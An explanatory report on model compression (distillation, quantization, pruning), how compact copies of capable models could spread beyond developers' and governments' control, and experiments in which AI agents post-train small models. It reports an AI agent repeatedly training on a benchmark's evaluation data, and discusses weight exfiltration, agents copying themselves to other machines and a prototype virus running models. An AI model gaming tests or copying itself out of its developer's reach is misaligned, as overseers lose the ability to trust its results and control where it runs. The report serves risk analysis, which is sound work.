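# AI-assisted research and the spread of capable models as smaller copies

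## How a large model is made smaller, and what counts as a copy

AI systems now do part of the research that makes AI models cheaper and smaller, and a small model is easier to move, steal, publish or run unnoticed than a large one. If capable AI helps to make smaller versions of itself and those versions spread, capable systems may end up beyond the control of their developers and of governments. To judge this possibility, readers need to know what a model consists of, how engineers shrink one, and how much the smaller model has in common with the original.

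### Weights, training and running

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of one. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. How good a model is depends mostly on its weights, the numbers learned in training that the program uses in its calculations at every step. Weights are also called parameters, and engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion parameters in 64 layers, according to the Qwen team that built it.

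Training sets a model's weights and is the expensive part. First, pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model language, general knowledge and broad reasoning. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. (*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, places a stage of specialist study between the two.) Running a model does not change the weights. It requires enough memory to hold them and enough computing power to do the arithmetic for each token, but nothing further from the developer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, put the size of a leading model's weights at several terabytes. She added that a thief who gets this file has the model's capabilities without needing the team, the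 months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, under a permissive licence (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, 2026). A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on servers that the company controls. Customers send it text through a website or an API (an interface for other programs) and get text back, so the company can filter requests, watch accounts for misuse and cut users off. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this to people who run the weights on their own machines, and those people can also retrain the model as they like.

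### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, introduced the standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move the ability of large, slow networks into models small and fast enough to serve many users. They observed that a network classifying a photograph of a BMW gives nearly all the probability to the right label, but also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between those two small probabilities carries information about how the network generalizes, which is missing from an ordinary training label such as "BMW".

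Probabilities so close to zero have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them first. A network computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They add a temperature T to it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T flattens the distribution. For example, made-up scores of 10 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot give probabilities of 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005% at T = 1, and 77%, 17% and 6% at T = 4. The order is the same, but the difference between the garbage truck and the carrot is now large enough for a student to learn from.

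Training runs as a loop. The teacher processes an example and yields its softened probabilities, the student processes the same example at the same temperature, a loss function measures the mismatch, and the training algorithm nudges the student's weights to reduce it. Where the correct labels are also available, the loss combines the two:

L = α · CE(labels, student) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

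CE is cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, which is large when the student (here at temperature 1) gives the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's softened probabilities and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels. Their paper uses cross-entropy in the second term too. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this version exceeds KL only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, so minimizing either gives the same result.

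The factor T² corrects a side effect of the softening. Without this factor, the gradient of the second term with respect to each of the student's scores is (q − p)/T. At high temperatures, the gap q − p itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient falls roughly as 1/T². Raising the temperature would therefore also reduce the teacher's share of the loss.

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples, so its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the large network gave that digit when shown other digits. It still classified 98.6%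 of the 3s in the test set correctly after the researchers raised a single number that was holding down its estimate for that class. They tuned that number on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the result.

In a language model, the classes are tokens, and the teacher produces a new distribution at every position in a text. Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so a student learning from it can get a probability for each of them at every position, whereas a student learning from plain text gets one token.

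Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only its text, so they cannot use the teacher's distribution in the loss. Instead, they send the teacher many prompts, collect its answers, and train the student to predict those answers token by token, as though people had written them. Each token in an answer is one random draw from the teacher's distribution, so over many samples, as Thinking Machines points out, the training aims at the same target. A single draw conveys far less than the whole distribution, but training on text works even if the two models have different vocabularies. Toner told the senators that distillation is commonly used today to produce training data in this way. Answers that include the working are more useful than bare results. In Mint's *Here's why AI model distillation has gained spotlight in AI race*, the security researcher Florian Tramèr compared the difference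 to that between a book of hard mathematics problems with only the final solutions and one that sets out all the steps.

Text written by the teacher shows the student only situations that the teacher got into. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and it makes further mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from older work on imitation learning that, in the worst case, the harm from a small error rate grows with the square of the number of steps. The problem matters most for long chains of reasoning and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions.

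In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how probable each token of it is. Training then makes a token less likely where the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, and more likely where it is higher. Thinking Machines compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for its final result, is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having each of your moves graded from blunder to brilliant. Thinking Machines also quotes figures from the Qwen team for an earlier Qwen model, for which on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and produced a higher mathematics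 score.

This procedure needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Developers can get these from their own models, and anyone can get them from an open-weight teacher they download. Customers of a closed model generally can't, so the cheaper and more effective method is mostly available to people who already have a strong model's weights.

The best available teacher does not always produce the best student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which, for a student of fixed size and a fixed amount of training, improving the teacher helped up to a point, after which further improvement made the student worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a conference paper from 2026, adds that on-policy distillation needs a teacher and student with compatible patterns of reasoning, and a teacher with abilities beyond what the student has already met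 in training.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, compare it to saving a picture with fewer colours. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values, while 4 bits allow only 16. To limit the rounding error, the software divides the weights into small groups of, say, 32, stores a scaling factor for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on its group's scale. Anyone who has the file can do this after training. A developer can get better results by simulating the rounding during a last stretch of training, so that the weights settle at values where rounding reduces the model's quality less. Yvinec and Culliton, who work at Google, did this for about 5,000 steps, using the unrounded model's probabilities as the target, which is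 a form of distillation. By their measure of how well the model predicts text, this removed 54% of the loss in quality from 4-bit storage. Some formats use even fewer bits. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a model for phones that stores some parts at 2 bits and takes up about 1 GB.

Pruning deletes weights. An engineer estimates which parts of the network contribute least, removes them, and repairs the damage with further training. The cuts can reduce the network's width (fewer units in each layer) or its depth (fewer layers). For models of up to 15 billion parameters, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends cutting width and repairing the damage by distillation from the unpruned original. The researchers cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion, and the smaller model needed a fortieth as much training text as an earlier 8-billion-parameter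 model. A developer can therefore train only the largest member of a model family from scratch and cut the others from it, as *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes. Many of the largest models can also be cut in another way because they are mixtures of experts. They contain large pools of alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them to process any one token. Such a model takes little computation to run for its size, but all of it has to sit in memory. In *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), removing half the experts from two coding models caused no detectable loss on the main coding test. However, other abilities suffered, and the best way of choosing experts for one model did significantly worse on the other.

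### File sizes and transfer times

The space that a model's weights take up depends on two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model of 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming, has 32 GB of memory, so only the 4-bit version fits on it. A connection of 1 Gbit/s moves 125 MB per second if nothing slows it down, which gives these times:

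| Parameters | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 7 min 12 s |
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1 min 48 s |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min |
| 2.4 trillion | 8 | 2.4 TB | 5 h 20 min |

The last row corresponds to the largest Qwen3.8 model, whose weights Qwen published two days before those of the 27-billion-parameter one.

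In practice, files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Bernhard Brieger, in *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, reports quantizing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 bits on a single RTX 5090 in about 90 minutes, a week after its release. His version takes up roughly 20 GB because he kept 12.4% of the parameters at 16 bits to protect the more sensitive parts of the network, and because the scaling factors also take space. Running the model requires more memory for the text it is processing. With about 160,000 tokens, his version filled 31.4 of the card's 32 GB. He could not measure how much the rounding reduced quality, because the original does not fit on the card alongside it. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* reports shrinking the same model to 10.15 GB, at about 2.5 bits per weight, with no measurable loss on three tests, though the developers were testing their own product.

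Bandwidth does little to stop a model of either size from spreading, since even the largest file in the table would transfer overnight on an ordinary fast connection. The two sizes differ more in the hardware needed to run them. One terabyte of weights alone fills the memory of 32 such gaming cards, which somebody has to buy or rent, connect and power. The 4-bit model runs on one card in a desktop computer. It also transfers in less than two minutes, which leaves a defender little time to notice.

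### Exact copies, compact copies and know-how

An exact copy is the same weights on another machine. It can do whatever the original can do, and comparing the two files will prove that they are identical. Making one requires the weights file, so either the developer publishes it or somebody takes it. Exfiltration is the usual word for the unauthorized removal of weights from a developer's systems, whether by people or by a model.

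A compact copy is a smaller model that reproduces much of a larger model's capability, and how closely it resembles the original depends on the method. Quantization yields the same network with rounding errors, and pruning yields part of the same network with some retraining. Both require the original weights, so a developer can prevent them by keeping its weights file secure. Distillation from text would still be possible, because it requires only an account, a large number of the model's answers, and a student model to train on them. The student must already have a fair command of language, so in practice it is an open-weight model or one of the distiller's own. The result is a copy only in a looser sense. Mint notes that the student does not inherit the teacher's weights, architecture or full capabilities, and Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can replace or speed up some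 phases of building a model but cannot steal one wholesale.

No sharp line separates a copy from a student model that has learned only one of its teacher's skills, such as programming. For questions of control, it matters whether the smaller model can do the particular thing that gave people a reason to restrict the larger one, such as breaking into computer systems. How closely the two models resemble each other otherwise hardly matters.

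Know-how consists of the network designs, training recipes and practical tricks people need to make copies or new models. Toner observes that a secret of this kind often fits into a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. People can't use know-how without chips, data and often a model to start from. But nobody can delete it, and people who have it can make new copies after the old ones are gone. The know-how for quantization is already public. Brieger's page gives his procedure in a few dozen lines of code, with all the settings. An AI system that does research on shrinking models produces know-how before it produces any copy.

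Most compact copies exist for ordinary commercial reasons. Small models cost less to run and respond faster, so developers routinely distill their own largest models. Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is mostly about rivals that distilled the company's models without permission, but it still describes the technique as widely used and legitimate. Leading developers therefore have good reason to keep improving distillation whether or not anyone wants copies to spread, and what they learn works just as well for someone who does not own the teacher model.

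## The argument that AI research done by AI leads to copies nobody controls

Developers would make their models smaller and cheaper for commercial reasons even if people did all the research. The argument about uncontrolled copies is that AI systems will help do this research, and that the resulting models will spread beyond the developers' control. The argument has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

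1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Developers publish figures on this, and experimenters have tested whether AI agents can train smaller models by themselves.
2. That research cuts the compute (computing power) that a given capability needs. Estimates of past efficiency gains bear on this, and so do the tests of AI agents.
3. When a capability needs less compute, more people can hold and run a model that has it. The evidence comes from measurements of how far small and open-weight models trail the strongest ones, and from experiments on what a smaller copy keeps and loses.
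4. Nobody can recall copies from other people's machines. Case reports of leaked and released models bear on this, as do experiments in which models copy themselves.
5. Some capabilities are dangerous even if somebody else has a stronger model. Whether this is true depends on what defenders can do before and after copies spread.

The argument's conclusion is that dangerous capabilities will end up in systems that neither developers nor governments can switch off. AI systems that do research mostly affect how soon this happens. For more than a decade, people have been reducing the compute that models need, so someone who expects little from AI researchers can accept the rest of the argument and allow more years for it. The argument would be weakened much more if copies could be recalled, or if defenders with better models could prevent the harm.

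### Three routes out

The developer can publish the weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the resulting spread as immediate and irreversible.

An outsider can get an exact copy of the model by stealing its weights, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. An outsider can also imitate the model by distilling it without the developer's permission, which is known as adversarial distillation, but this produces at best a compact copy.

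The model can also spread itself. An AI agent that can read its own weights, or download a suitable open-weight model, might set up a working copy on another machine without human help. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have already built a prototype virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects.

Research on smaller models makes all three routes easier. It lets people without a data centre use a published model, shortens the time a thief needs to move the file, and increases the number of machines on which a self-replicating model could run. The developer alone decides whether to publish a model. Theft depends on how well the developer guards its servers, imitation on how well it watches its customers, and self-replication on what it lets its agents reach.

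Capabilities can also spread without any model leaving its developer. If training becomes cheap enough, an outsider can train an equivalent model from scratch, and the developer cannot prevent it. Pilz and colleagues focus on this case in their account of diffusion.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues start from money. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b operations, and that budget produces a model with performance p:

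b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware, which converts dollars into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance. Processors for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a common test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

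Each improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each improvement also gives everyone, including the richest developer, a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues show how the two combine by imagining three actors with constant budgets: a large compute investor such as a frontier developer, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. In their example, a model gains some capability X when its performance passes a threshold, and at first none of the three can reach it. The large investor can reach it after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor is far beyond X and may have found a capability Y that nobody else has.

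Leaders therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first. This gives them and their governments time to test the model, warn others and prepare defences. They may lose some of that time, since developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after customers find out. A small group might also reach a specialized dangerous capability before any frontier developer does. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and Pilz and colleagues think that tools like it could play a part in developing biological weapons.

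In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling, because leaders gain almost nothing from further efficiency while everyone else catches up. This happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s.

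### How fast the cost falls

If a capability costs $100 million to train and better methods divide the compute it needs by g every year, training it will cost $100 million ÷ gᵗ after t years, assuming the price of compute stays the same. After two years, that is $11.1 million with g = 3 and $2.8 million with g = 6. If hardware also doubles its operations per dollar over the two years, the costs fall to $5.6 million and $1.4 million.

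These sums cover only the final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that such runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. An imitator who already knows what works can skip many of the experiments, but probably not all.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Its lead author, Anson Ho, works at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The study starts from a standard formula for a language model's prediction error L:

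L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A newer model then performs as though it had more parameters and text than it has, and the growth rates measure how fast methods improved. On data from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of three each year. The 95% confidence interval, which Ho later recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64.

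The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, which makes it hard to follow progress over long periods. Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability, C. They assumed that

C = k · log F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models in which the members differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. However, the three families on their own give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and their confidence intervals stretch from 1, which would mean no progress at all,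 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closest to measuring the access effect. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, draws a line through those that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gives a factor of 60. MIRI forecast a factor of 20 for the following year.

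In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews these estimates, including his own, and settles on a best guess of 10. Over two years, the rates have very different consequences:

| Estimate | Yearly factor (range) | Cost of a $100M capability after two years | Cost across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (1.5–64) | $11.1M | $44M to $24,000 |
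| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | $2.8M | $100M to $40,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | $1M | $25M to $40,000 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 (2–200) | $250,000 | $25M to $2,500 |

It is hard to believe that anyone could match a $100 million training run for $2,500 two years later. Extrapolating from a few models can produce absurd results. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, in a year. He also gives reasons why the more moderate figures could be too high. Developers tune their models to the tests, and his 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. A critic of that assumption calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Still, several methods put the yearly fall in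 required compute at a factor of at least two or three, which is enough for the argument.

Efficiency gains seem to depend on scale, which matters more for copies than the exact rate of progress. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared today's standard network design, the transformer, with an older one. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. Cunningham and colleagues report figures from the same researchers for the first stage of training, where efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. At 1.5, the $100 million capability would still cost $44 million after two years. People with small budgets would then gain least from progress, which would weaken the access effect for the group the argument relies on. But the experiments used tiny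 models, and Ho points out that applying the results to large ones means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Cheaper training also does not necessarily produce a smaller model. The compute for a training run grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A method that needs less text saves money in training, but the finished model takes up as much memory as before. Ho and his co-authors separated the two factors and found what they call weak evidence that most of the gain came from better use of text. Estimates of training efficiency are therefore stronger evidence that more people can train a capable model than that more people can run one.

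Distillation supports the second claim more strongly. Ho and colleagues give the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires a stronger teacher model, so it can't advance the frontier, but it can copy a capability that already exists. They left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate because the student's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

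Their scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, also gives a rough idea of the performance effect. With constant training compute, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year because leaders were also using more compute. Someone whose compute never grew would therefore match today's frontier models in a few years, but by then they would be further behind the leaders than when they started.

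### Would AI researchers speed this up?

"AI improving itself" can mean very different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes help with research, which AI systems already give, from a sustained process in which they generate, test and carry out one improvement after another with little human direction. It remains uncertain whether they can sustain such a process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes calling a gain recursive if the system has helped to build a successor that needs less work to achieve another gain of similar size. By this standard, an AI system that writes code quickly has not shown a recursive gain until the next system proves better at research.

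Developers report that AI's share of the work is growing fast. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that AI systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days. Both reports are the companies' own assessments of their work. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who introduced the standard form of distillation, and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed in a personal capacity.

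Their reasoning starts from the fact that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. A company can run copies of an AI researcher in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These would build better AI researchers, who would do the next round of work. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The paper uses central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If research became fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

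The paper does not present this as certain, and says that limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Ho, who has looked closely at r, thinks that published estimates of it could be too high or too low. They use the threefold rate of progress, which he now considers too low, but they also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs. On balance, he became more sceptical of an explosion but did not rule one out.

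Cunningham and colleagues examine present conditions, in which AI does only part of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep speeding up progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed constant. It could if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

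(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from how the index rises with compute. The middle quantity, the gain in research productivity per index point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

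To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues take two Claude models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, so each point increased their speed by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they see signs that the effect of each point is growing.

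The margin is thin because it depends on the lowest efficiency estimate. With a sixfold yearly gain in the same formula, the threshold drops to about 9%, which equals the reported figure, and with Ho's guess of tenfold, to about 7%. This doesn't prove an acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed, and engineering is only part of research. The inputs to research may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Public data aren't enough to determine whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

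Several things could stop the loop from closing. Even very clever researchers need compute for experiments, and agents in one test of speeding up a training run soon exhausted the easy improvements. Each trip around the loop also takes time, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can run away towards infinity only if that time quickly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without running away towards infinity, so his result excludes only the most extreme scenarios.

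The argument requires only that AI systems doing research keep efficiency rising at about its recent pace, particularly for small models. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that can be checked with few resources, such as running models more efficiently. Making a model smaller is another example, since a researcher can run the original and the reduced version on the same tests and compare the scores. These gains have limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can at best become twice as fast. But a single improvement may be enough to let a model run on a desktop computer instead of a rented server.

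AI systems that do research could also reverse the bias towards large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods may have favoured large runs because the people developing the methods expected more compute every year. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might instead look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

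### Does the leader's advantage protect everyone else?

The performance effect suggests an objection to this argument. If the strongest models always belong to a few large developers, these developers can use them to defend everyone else. For example, a leading model could find software flaws so that people can fix them before other people's weaker models exploit them. AI research by AI might even extend the lead because, as Pilz and colleagues note, the developer with the best models would also have the most capable automated researchers.

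The reply is that a better model helps only where defence can keep up with attack. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Where attackers have this advantage, a weaker model that can do the harm remains dangerous no matter how far ahead the leader gets. A practical obstacle is that a defensive system might need permission to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for a person, or to read private messages to detect manipulation. And if the most capable models are hard to control, nobody can safely rely on them for defence.

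The leader's advantage also gives defenders time, and the rates above give a rough estimate of how much. If a capability costs $100 million to train today, someone with $1 million can afford it after 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year, after 2.6 years if it falls sixfold, and after two years if it falls tenfold. Defenders have this long only if nobody publishes, steals or distills the leader's model in the meantime. A pause in frontier development doesn't give them longer, because the cost of matching existing models continues to fall for everyone else.

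The strength of the objection therefore depends on the capability. It is fairly strong for attacks on software, where a defender can use an early lead to fix a flaw permanently, but weak for biological weapons.

### How much can a small copy do without a data centre?

Someone with a stolen model and one graphics card has far less AI labour than a frontier developer. The millions of AI researchers in the intelligence-explosion paper would run on a leading company's existing data centres, which a thief does not get by taking the weights. Pilz and colleagues point out that compute limits how many instances of a model anyone can run, so a developer could run far more of them for defence, even against a model as good as its own. A stolen copy is also unlikely to continue the research that produced it, because much of that work consists of experiments on large amounts of hardware. Governments could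 also require cloud companies to identify their customers and shut down harmful models.

Limited hardware restricts what a copy can do, but some kinds of harm don't require scale. Flooding a country with personalized propaganda takes many instances of a model, while one instance is enough to help a person plan the production of a pathogen. People also don't need to own the hardware they use. Criminals have long run their software on other people's machines, and the prototype virus uses the processors of the computers it infects. Hardware also becomes less of a limit as models become more efficient to run, because the same machines can do more work. Oversight of cloud companies does not cover models that people run on their own computers. It is most useful against large operations and attempts to repeat frontier research outside the large developers.

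### Would a model want a successor?

In some versions of the argument, a model improves or spreads itself on its own initiative. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason for expecting this. A system can probably get more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter, so AI systems that can improve themselves probably will.

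Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a capable AI system has more complicated incentives than the usual account assumes. People worry about building highly capable AI because they don't know how to make sure it will share their goals, and an AI system that builds a more capable successor runs the same risk. In a reply to readers on the AI Alignment Forum, where he posts as petersalib, he says that changing its own code instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the altered system might also end up with different goals and would then want to keep them.

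On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Salib said the danger is somewhat lower than usually thought if AI systems can recognize the risk of improving themselves before they are able to do it. If the ability to improve themselves comes first, they may use it before they see any reason not to.

The simplest reply is that developers can assign AI research to a model whether or not it wants to do it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* accepts that an AI system may be unable to build a stronger one that shares its values, but adds that its makers will have it do the work anyway. Companies already assign the tasks when AI does AI research today. A model with Salib's concerns would have to refuse or do the work badly, and its developer would have good reason to train it not to. Competition also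 makes reluctance less effective, because systems that don't care about preserving their goals will go ahead even if others hold back.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of copy than for others. A model that makes an exact copy of itself takes almost none of the risk that Salib describes, and quantizing the copy adds little risk. Only experiments can show which of its teacher's traits a distilled student inherits. A model that cared about its goals would therefore have reason to prefer exact copies to distilled ones. Exact copies of a frontier model also need the most hardware, which makes them the hardest to hide.

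## Experiments in which AI agents train smaller models

People can already tell AI agents to build successor models, and several research groups have measured how well the agents do it. Most of these experiments test post-training. The agent gets a small base model, which has only been through pre-training, and has to make it useful. A few newer experiments test compression, where the agent has to fit a finished model into less memory.

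### Ten hours on one processor

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and Gemma 3 from Google. Each run paired one model with one of seven tests, which cover contest mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, programming, function calling (writing an exact command for another program), creative writing and health advice. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, but was given no training data or starter code. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring software or start from any other model.

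The overall score is a weighted average, in which test i has the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ)

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Here "official" is the score of the versions that the companies post-trained themselves, and "base" is the score before post-training. Tests on which the companies' own post-training gains little therefore count for more, and contest mathematics has about three times the weight of function calling. The base models scored 7.5%. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the official versions scored 51.1%.

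Part of that gain was easy to achieve. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises their score to 18.1% without any training. About a third of Opus 4.6's total improvement came from function calling, where it raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. In contest mathematics, it raised the average only from 1.7% to 5%, while the official versions scored 29.2%. But agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, about six months before the study, scored 9.9%.

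In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3 to program. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep test questions out, and began training on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing configuration file, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62, and the processor cost at most about $30.

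In three cases an agent beat the official version. Gemma 3 reached 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and SmolLM3 reached 91%, compared with 84%. In the third case, the agent's version led by two points in science. Companies train their models for many abilities at once, so a model trained for a single test has an advantage on that test. There is also reason for some caution about the 89%, because the agent that produced it, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on the evaluation data for function calling in other runs. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit every run and replaced the score with the base model's wherever it found cheating, so the result is valid only if the audit missed no cheating.

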